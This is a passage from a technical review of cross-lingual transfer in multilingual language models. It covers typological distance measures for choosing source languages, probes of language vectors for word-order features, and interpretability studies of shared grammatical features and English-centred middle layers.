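| Full features and dataset statistics | 0.788 | 0.827 | 0.665 |

Reducing typology to a few distances therefore discards useful information, as it did in the invented example. But once the ranker had dataset statistics, the full features added almost nothing. Distance in the family tree contributed most to the rankers for XLM-R and mBERT, followed by word overlap. For the LSTM, word overlap contributed most, followed by family-tree distance. For XLM-R, the best single Grambank feature contributed less than a twentieth as much as the family tree. Rice and colleagues suggest that family stands in for many grammatical features, which fits Grambank's finding that inheritance explains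 much of the variation in grammar. Since 13 of the 20 target languages are Indo-European, the rankers had little chance to learn about similarity between unrelated languages.

### How the answer changes with the task

In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) covered 263 languages from 33 families. For tagging and parsing, they trained models on each of 70 source languages and tested them on 153 targets. For sorting sentences into seven topics, they used 194 languages as both source and target. They calculated the correlation between similarity and transfer performance separately for each target language, comparing all the sources on the same test sentences, and averaged the results over the targets. This avoids the main weakness of the English-only design.

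Syntactic similarity was the best predictor of transfer for both parsing (average correlation 0.57) and tagging (0.37). Similarity in sound systems predicted little. For a topic classifier that counted short letter sequences, the best predictor was the share of three-letter sequences common to both datasets (0.65). When the classifier used mBERT's representations instead, no measure exceeded 0.27. Accuracy depended instead on whether mBERT had been trained on the languages, averaging 68.3 per cent when it had been trained on both and 33.2 per cent when it had been trained on neither.

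Blaschke and colleagues also measured how many points a developer would lose by choosing the top source on one measure instead of the best source:

| Measure | Parsing | Tagging | Topics, letter sequences | Topics, mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax (URIEL) | 7 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| Grammar (Grambank) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Family tree | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Basic vocabulary | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Overlap between datasets | 11 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
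| Sound patterns | 13 | 15 | 17 | 12 |
| Amount of training data | 21 | 29 | – | – |

Losses vary by about 10 points from one target language to the next, so a one-point difference between choosing the source by syntax and choosing it by family is negligible. If a close relative has a treebank, picking it works about as well as consulting a typological database. Trying the three syntactically closest sources reduces the parsing loss from 7 points to 3, but choosing among them requires some labelled sentences in the target language.

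A parser with a small loss can still perform poorly. The average labelled score was 78.4 within a language and 20.6 between languages. In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, ten annotated sentences helped more than typology. In Lauscher and colleagues' experiments, ten annotated sentences raised mBERT's average parsing score from 53.0 to 66.7.

The parsing result contradicts the LangRank result, in which syntactic distance was a weak guide. Blaschke and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies used different sets of languages and Lin and colleagues sometimes added training data in the target language. The second reason cannot apply to parsing, where both groups trained only on the source language. Differences in how the distances were calculated may also have contributed. Blaschke and colleagues recalculated theirs from the features and skipped missing values, because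 lang2vec's ready-made distances wrongly give some languages the maximum distance from every other language.

### Why the rival predictors overlap

Related languages resemble each other in vocabulary as well as grammar, and neighbours borrow words and often use the same script, so languages such as Danish and Norwegian are close on every measure. In Blaschke and colleagues' data, similarity in basic vocabulary correlated with family relationship at 0.87, and Grambank similarity correlated with both at nearly 0.6. Data size also overlaps with typology, because many of the languages with the most text are European. Lauscher and colleagues note that languages close to English tend to have more training text, so their English-only design could not fully separate typology from data size.

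Blaschke and colleagues converted every dataset to Latin letters to separate the effect of script from that of other factors. The correlation between shared characters and topic-classification accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.11, while the correlation between similarity in basic vocabulary and accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.61. Average accuracy across languages rose only slightly, from 20.1 to 22.5 per cent. For this classifier, a common script helped mainly by letting it recognize words that the languages shared.

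A model's own representations can replace these measures. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense, 2025) uses mBERT or XLM-R to find, for each token of an unlabelled target text, the five tokens from the source datasets with the most similar internal representations. It then ranks the source datasets by how many of these neighbours each supplies. For French *probablement*, the neighbours include Italian *probabilmente* and English *likely*.

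With the largest pool of sources, training mBERT on the five datasets this method ranked highest gave an average tagging accuracy of 73.4 per cent, against 58.7 for LangRank's choices. When the pool contained only the largest datasets, the averages were 74.6 and 70.6. Much of LangRank's disadvantage therefore came from picking poor small datasets. The method needs some text in the target language, though as few as 25 examples can be enough. It works worst for languages that the model represents badly, but typological distance can still be used for those.

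### Recalibrated URIEL+ distances

Ng and colleagues tried to improve the distances in URIEL+, which places each language at one point on the map, so English sits near London. They replaced the point with the countries where speakers live and measured how far one language's speakers would have to move to match the distribution of the other's. URIEL+ also gives the shared ancestry of German and English the same weight as the much older link between German and Hindi. They instead placed the family tree in a curved space whose distances preserve its branching. For typology, they grouped features that vary together into 325 clusters, so "verb last" and "verb in the middle" no longer count as independent evidence.

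They trained LangRank on the old and new distances and measured the loss from its first choice as a percentage of the best source's score. (A fall from 20 to 13 is therefore a loss of 35 per cent, so these figures are not comparable with Blaschke and colleagues'.) The table shows the loss with URIEL+, the change from each replacement, and the loss from simply choosing the nearest source by the average of the three new distances:

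| Task | URIEL+ | Typology | Geography | Family | Nearest by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 6.2 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 3.5 |
| Translation | 12.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −4.5 | 11.2 |
| Entity linking | 30.0 | −1.2 | −7.4 | +3.6 | 25.6 |
| Tagging (70 sources) | 27.4 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.6 | 21.3 |
| Parsing (70 sources) | 35.6 | −1.8 | +0.7 | −3.9 | 36.7 |
| Topics (SIB-200) | 16.9 | −1.4 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 14.4 |
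| Topics (Taxi1500) | 38.1 | −0.9 | −2.1 | +2.7 | 46.7 |

The new typological distances helped in all seven of these tests, but by at most 2.4 points, and several gains are within the margin of error. The new family distances helped grammatical tasks and hurt topic classification. The plain average is useful because it requires no transfer experiments, and it beat a ranker trained on URIEL+ in seven of the nine tests that Ng and colleagues ran. But it failed badly on Taxi1500, which has the most target languages (799).

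### What the correlations establish

A developer can use a measure without knowing why it works, and the main risk is that the new language differs from those in the studies. Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, trained a model to predict how well 24 languages transfer to one another from typological features alone. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.705 with the measured values when one language in a pair was new to it, and about 0.41 when both were. A comparison model without typology reached 0.62, but there were too few data to tell whether the difference from 0.705 was real. They also found that the choice of best source language is sensitive to differences in script and resources, which typological features don't record.

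Correlations are weaker evidence about causes. The source-target pairs, like Hirak and colleagues' 364 scores, come from far fewer languages and still fewer families. Even a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation between sources unexplained. To show that word order itself affects transfer, researchers would have to change a source's word order while keeping its vocabulary, script and amount of text the same, as the experiments with rewritten English did for other questions.

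Most of this evidence comes from mBERT, XLM-R and smaller models. Ebrahimi and colleagues left out large language models because many are trained on fewer languages. Ng and colleagues repeated the Taxi1500 test with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), released in 2024. Choosing sources with URIEL+ led to a loss of 40.8 per cent, similar to the loss with mBERT, and the new typological and family distances had effects in the same direction as with mBERT. The new geographic distances had clearly helped with mBERT but did not help with Llama, although Ng and colleagues write that the significant effects were consistent across both models.

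*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports stronger transfer of syntactic mechanisms between languages with similar URIEL syntax vectors. For agreement in number and gender, the effect of distance was greater in larger models. Because the interventions change the models and not the languages, shared tokens or related words could explain part of the link between distance and transfer.

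Which single source language is best is often the wrong question for current chat models, because developers train them on many languages at once and users can request a task in a new language without further training. Typological distance could still help in choosing which languages to add to a training mixture or which solved examples to put in a prompt, but the single-source studies don't test either use.

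## Tests of what models represent about language types

The transfer studies take their distances from databases compiled by linguists. A model trained on many languages might learn some of the same facts from text alone, and since 2017 researchers have looked for them inside models. Finding them would support the reply to Bender that text already contains the structure she wanted developers to add by hand.

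### Learning a language vector and probing it

Suppose one network translates many languages into English. Its developers start each sentence with a marker for the source language, such as French, and the network represents the marker, like any other token, as a list of numbers. The numbers start out random, and nobody assigns them meanings. After each batch of sentences, training adjusts them along with the rest of the network to make the correct translations more probable. After millions of sentences, the list for French contains whatever helped the network translate French, and researchers use it as a language vector.

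To find out whether the vectors contain a feature such as the order of verb and object, researchers fit a probe to languages whose order a database records. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

> P(object before verb) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*l* + *b*)))

Here *l* is the language vector, *w* contains one weight for each number in *l*, and *b* is a constant. With *w* = (2, −2), *b* = 0 and a vector of (0.9, 0.1), the probability is 0.83. Researchers fit *w* and *b* on some languages and predict the feature for the others. If the probe does better than guessing on those other languages, the vectors contain information that correlates with verb-object order.

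Malaviya, Neubig and Littell (2017), in *Learning Language Representations for Typology Prediction*, trained an LSTM to translate the Bible from 1,017 languages into English. They combined the vector of each language's marker with the network's average internal state over all sentences in that language, and fitted a probe for each URIEL feature. For comparison, they predicted features from the three nearest languages by family and geography. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

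| Prediction from | Syntax | Phonology | Sound inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 69.9 | 77.9 | 85.2 |
| Learned vectors | 77.1 | 85.8 | 90.1 |
| Three nearest languages | 83.1 | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| Nearest languages and learned vectors | 86.3 | 89.0 | 91.0 |

Accuracy in predicting whether the object comes before the verb rose from 51.0 per cent when guessing the most common value to 80.9 per cent with the learned vectors. But the nearest languages alone predicted syntax better than the learned vectors did. The results for sounds are also suspicious, since the network was trained only on text. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it learned clusters of neighbouring languages from their syntax, which made the sounds common in each region predictable too. Some syntactic features could also have been predicted indirectly in this way.

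Bjerva and Augenstein (2018), in *From Phonology to Syntax*, compared the numbers in a language vector to the switches in Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar, which set a language to "head first" or "head last", for example, except that the numbers are continuous. They took vectors for 975 languages from an earlier character-level language model and trained them further on specific tasks. Their probe gave each language the WALS value of the language with the most similar vector. With vectors trained further on part-of-speech tagging, the probe predicted word-order features correctly in 80.8 per cent of cases, while always guessing the most common value was correct in 76.8 per cent. For a language family excluded from the probe's data, the figures were 94.5 and 82.5 per cent. Further training on inflecting words gave similar gains for morphological features, but training on two pronunciation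 tasks did not improve the predictions for sound systems.

The samples were small, with 27 languages for tagging and 29 for inflection, and contained many Indo-European languages. Holding out a whole family is sensible, but if its members mostly have the same word order, a probe that predicts that order by chance will be right about nearly all of them. This may be why the scores were higher for an unseen family than for randomly chosen languages, although an unseen family should be harder.

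### How relatives inflate a score

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a language vector has only two numbers, which record how much the language's vocabulary resembles that of Turkic and of Romance languages, and contains nothing about grammar. The probe trains on Turkish, Azerbaijani, Spanish and Italian and learns the weights given above, so it answers "object first" whenever the first number is larger:

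| Test language | Vector | Probe's answer | Actual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | (0.8, 0.2) | object first | object first |
| Portuguese | (0.1, 0.8) | verb first | verb first |
| Lakota (North America) | (0.3, 0.2) | object first | object first |
| Enga (New Guinea) | (0.2, 0.3) | verb first | object first |
| Yoruba (Nigeria) | (0.3, 0.2) | object first | verb first |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | (0.2, 0.3) | verb first | verb first |

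The probe is right every time on Kazakh and Portuguese, which have relatives in the training set, but only half the time, no better than chance, on the four unrelated languages. A researcher who tested only Kazakh and Portuguese would conclude that the vectors contain word order.

Östling and Kurfalı (2023), in *Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations*, showed the same effect with real vectors they computed from similarities between words. These vectors scored much higher when the training set included relatives of the test language. Such training sets are common. For example, *Informative Language Representation Learning for Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes leaving out one language at a time and predicting its features from the most similar of all the others, which will often be close relatives. Fisch and colleagues' parser probe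 is open to a similar doubt.

### Twelve sets of vectors under stricter controls

Östling and Kurfalı worked with Bible translations in 1,295 languages and compared twelve sets of vectors. Two sets contained only similarities between words and served as controls. Three came from earlier work, namely the two kinds that Malaviya and colleagues had learned and the character-level ones that Bjerva and Augenstein had started from. Östling and Kurfalı trained the other seven themselves, using these models:

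- a language model that predicts the next character
- a language model that predicts the meaning of the next word
- two models that turn one form of a word into another, for nouns and for verbs
- a model that predicts a word's meaning from its spelling
- two translation models, one into English and one out of it

When they predicted a feature of a language, they removed from the training set all languages from the same family or the same large region, such as Africa or Eurasia. They also removed languages that might have been in contact with it over long distances, which mattered for English and Arabic. They did 401 runs, drawing one language per family in each so that large families did not dominate. They scored the probes with an F-score averaged over the two values of each feature, on which guessing gives about 0.5.

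Only the model that predicts the next word's meaning produced vectors with clear information about word order. Its input was the same for all languages in one respect, because words with similar meanings had similar representations whatever the language. The network therefore needed the language vector mainly to know in which order the meanings would come. The table compares a probe on these vectors with a more direct method, in which Östling and Kurfalı copied grammatical annotations from parsed translations to the other languages and counted the orders. Both columns measure agreement with URIEL:

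| Order of | Probe on vectors | Counts from copied annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Object and verb | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Adposition and noun | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Numeral and noun | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Subject and verb | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Relative clause and noun | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Adjective and noun | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Counts from the Bible texts recover the order of adjectives and nouns, but the probe could not find it in the vectors.

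The vectors from the two word-form models scored about 0.7 on the order of object and verb, although those models were not trained on sentences. Östling and Kurfalı therefore compared the probe's answers with other features. The answers matched whether a language uses prefixes or suffixes better than they matched word order, by 0.19 for the noun model and 0.05 for the verb model. Languages that put the object before the verb tend to use suffixes, so a probe trained on word-order labels had learned to detect the position of affixes. Similarly, the probe for relative clauses scored only 0.65 on its own feature because it had learned to detect the order of adpositions, on which it scored 0.88.

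None of the other sets, including those from the two earlier studies, reached 0.7 on any feature. The character-level vectors' scores rose when related languages stayed in the training set, which suggests that those vectors mostly reflect similarities in vocabulary. The object-verb result for the word-meaning model hardly changed, as expected if its vectors contain the feature.

The strict design also makes real information harder to find, because each probe trains on few languages. For numerals, an average of 61 families had URIEL labels, and the score was 0.68. Training on the labels from copied annotations raised the number of families to 101 and the score to 0.76. The vectors of Malaviya and colleagues have 512 numbers each, so a probe had to fit far more weights than it had examples. Östling and Kurfalı limited the size of the weights to allow for this, but the probes could still have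 missed a weak signal. Östling and Kurfalı acknowledge that they did not establish why their results differ from the earlier ones. The learned vectors may still help fill gaps in a database, since adding them to a prediction from neighbouring languages improved it by 3.3 points.

### Continuous vectors and yes/no labels

Language vectors are continuous, but URIEL's labels are only 0 or 1. Östling and Kurfalı dropped languages for which URIEL records both orders, such as German for object and verb. Their scores therefore measure how well a probe separates clear cases and leave out the languages for which a continuous vector would be most informative. A probe's probability of 0.6 for "object first" means that the language lies near the boundary between the classes, not that 60 per cent of its objects come first.

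Errors in the labels also limit what a probe's score can show. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a probe that gives the true order for every language scores 95 per cent, the same score as a probe that is wrong about 5 per cent of languages when all the labels are correct. With the faulty labels, a probe could score 100 per cent only by reproducing the errors.

Östling and Kurfalı examined the languages for which their probe and counts agreed with each other but not with URIEL. For adpositions, the only such language was Serbian, which URIEL lists as having postpositions, although WALS correctly lists it as having prepositions. For the order of object and verb, there were five such languages. They found grammars or text counts for three, all of which have flexible word order. One of URIEL's sources lists Yine, a language of Peru, as putting the object before the verb, but according to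 a grammar, clauses beginning with the verb are somewhat more common.

Other disagreements come from differences in definition. For adjective order, Östling and Kurfalı counted only ten basic concepts, such as "good", "big" and "new", which Romance languages often put before the noun. Their counts and their probe therefore class several Romance languages as adjective-first, while WALS lists them as noun-first.

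Baylor and colleagues tried to predict proportions instead, with their gradient dataset, but their test was too small to be conclusive.

### Grammatical features that languages share

Large language models usually have no separate vector for each language, so researchers examine the models' internal states as they process sentences. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues studied the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, whose training text was over 90 per cent English, and Aya 23, built for 23 languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal space, and many respond to something recognizable, such as plural nouns.

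Brinkmann and colleagues then fitted probes for properties such as number, gender and tense in treebanks of the 23 languages, and identified the 32 features that influenced each probe most. For a given property, up to half of these features were shared by several languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When they removed every feature shared by at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy on Llama 3 fell to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64 per cent.

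Brinkmann and colleagues could often change the tense or number of a model's translation by changing the strength of just one of these features, and this rarely affected other properties. Some interventions failed or produced nonsense, and the researchers had to adjust the strength for each language.

The definition of a shared feature is broad, since a feature that only Spanish and Italian share counts as multilingual. The autoencoder also learned its features mostly from English text, so it may be better at finding properties that English marks. Gender is some evidence against a purely English pattern, since English marks it only on pronouns such as *he* and *she*.

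Two studies from 2026 looked for a more general property, whether a sentence is grammatical at all. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 English sentences and made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to tell the two apart from a model's internal state and applied it unchanged to sentences in six other languages that linguists or speakers had judged. The score is the chance that a random grammatical sentence ranks above a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is guessing. The last column shows the best of five probes trained on the other non-English languages:

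| Test language | Gemma 2 (9 billion), sentence probability | Gemma 2 (9 billion), English probe | Llama 3.2 (1 billion), English probe | Llama 3.2 (1 billion), best non-English probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
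| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

In every language, the English probe outperformed the probability that Gemma assigned to the sentence. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer from other languages to English dominating the representation space. However, the English probe's lead over the best of the others is at most 0.04 in every language except Swedish. The English probe was also trained on randomly damaged sentences, and the others on collections of human judgements, which contain subtler errors. Training every probe on damaged sentences in its own language would make the comparison fair.

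Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a simpler probe. They averaged a model's internal states for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of grammaticality. The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if its state points in that direction. They found such a direction in all 25 models they tested, which ranged from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, though it was very weak in the smallest.

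For five of the models, Li and Kim then applied English probes to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. In the two Llama models, these did nearly as well as probes trained in the test language, but the share of successful probes dropped sharply in Qwen3 (4 billion) and OLMo (7 billion). Li and Kim link good transfer to multilingual training, but this doesn't explain the drop in Qwen3, which was also trained on many languages. The threshold for success was low, since a probe only had to beat one trained on shuffled labels significantly and by at least five points. Successful probes within the non-English languages averaged 61.4 per cent accuracy.

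A model can transfer between languages without applying the same rules in each. It could use knowledge specific to Russian to detect a wrong case ending, then represent the presence of an error in the same place as it does for English. Li and Kim checked that their direction was not simply a response to improbable or implausible sentences, but they ran those checks only on English.

### English in the middle layers

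A transformer processes its input in a series of layers and normally makes a prediction only after the last one. The logit lens takes the final step, which turns an internal state into probabilities for the next token, and applies it to earlier layers. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used this method on Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word *fleur* ("flower").

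In the 80-layer version of Llama 2, no language stood out in layers 1 to 40. In layers 41 to 70, the English candidate word, such as *flower*, was usually more probable than the Chinese one, such as 花. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. The smaller versions showed the same sequence, as did tests in German, French and Russian.

Wendler and colleagues reject the apparent explanation that the model translates into English and then out again, because during the English phase the internal states had little in common with the directions that represent words in any language. They propose that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The tokenizer also matters. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose together with that of English, and every Chinese word in the test was a single token.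 When the task was to repeat a Russian word, the probability of English rose first, and only 13 per cent of the Russian words were single tokens.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the test from single words to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they checked whether the English equivalent had appeared in the earlier layers. In Mandarin, it had appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), 69 per cent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 (70 billion) and 41 per cent in Aya 23 (35 billion). English equivalents usually appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they seldom appeared for words such as articles and prepositions.

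Aya's training data covers the most languages, which may explain its low figure. The mix of training languages doesn't explain why Mixtral has a higher figure than Llama even for French and German, which are in both models' training data. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely more on English, but Aya is smaller than Llama and relies on English less.

They also tried to push the models towards a topic by adding a steering vector to the internal state. Subtracting the state for "hate" from the state for "love", for example, gives a vector for "love". Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens provides, because it compares languages directly and tests an effect on the output. The English vectors may also work better because the models represent English sentences more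 precisely, which would make the vectors less noisy.

Multilingual models do not always use English as their internal language. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) applied the logit lens to models trained mainly on Japanese, Chinese or English. On questions about geography and culture, LLM-jp-3, trained on Japanese and English, switched between those two. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 used English in 33 of 35 conditions despite its Chinese origin. Google's Gemma 3 used Chinese for some Japanese questions, but this may be an artefact, since the two languages share many characters and the method identifies a language from single tokens.

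The researchers expected models to answer more accurately when they kept to one internal language, and tried to disturb the models by adding long passages in other languages to the prompt. Inconsistency in the internal language should then have had a strong negative correlation with accuracy, but the correlation ranged from −0.97 to 0.98, depending on the model and the languages. Each value rests on only five points, and some models got almost no questions right in some languages, so the test can't rule out an effect of the internal language on accuracy.

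### What "language-agnostic" means inside a model

Schut and colleagues distinguish three possibilities: a model may work in a space centred on English, in one specific to the input language, or in a language-agnostic one. Evidence for shared features is compatible with evidence for English in the middle layers, because a space can be common to all languages and still be closer to one of them. "Shared" is therefore a safer term than "language-agnostic". A model with a shared plural feature stores "plural" in the same place for French and Turkish, but calling its space language-agnostic would also require showing that it suits Turkish as well as it suits English.

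A plural feature shared across languages could cause errors in Turkish, where nouns stay singular after a number, so "three houses" is *üç ev*, literally "three house". If the feature followed English usage, it would be active after the word for "three" in both languages and push the model towards the incorrect *üç evler*. Brinkmann and colleagues warn of such mismatches, noting that languages distribute the same category differently and that Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German. They did not test whether the shared features cause errors of this kind.

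If the concepts in Llama 2 resemble English, Bender's argument would apply to training text as well as to researchers' habits, since nobody designed the concepts that way. Like the n-gram model, such a model could favour English without containing any rules of English.

Bender defines language independence by performance, so a model's internal representations alone cannot show whether it is language-independent in her sense. A model could work through English-like concepts and score equally well in every language. Schut and colleagues write that English-centred processing makes models worse in other languages, but their experiments measure how often English words appear and how well steering works, not accuracy. Researchers could test this link by comparing errors on distinctions that English makes, such as singular and plural, with errors on those it lacks, such as most case endings, in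 models trained on different shares of English text.
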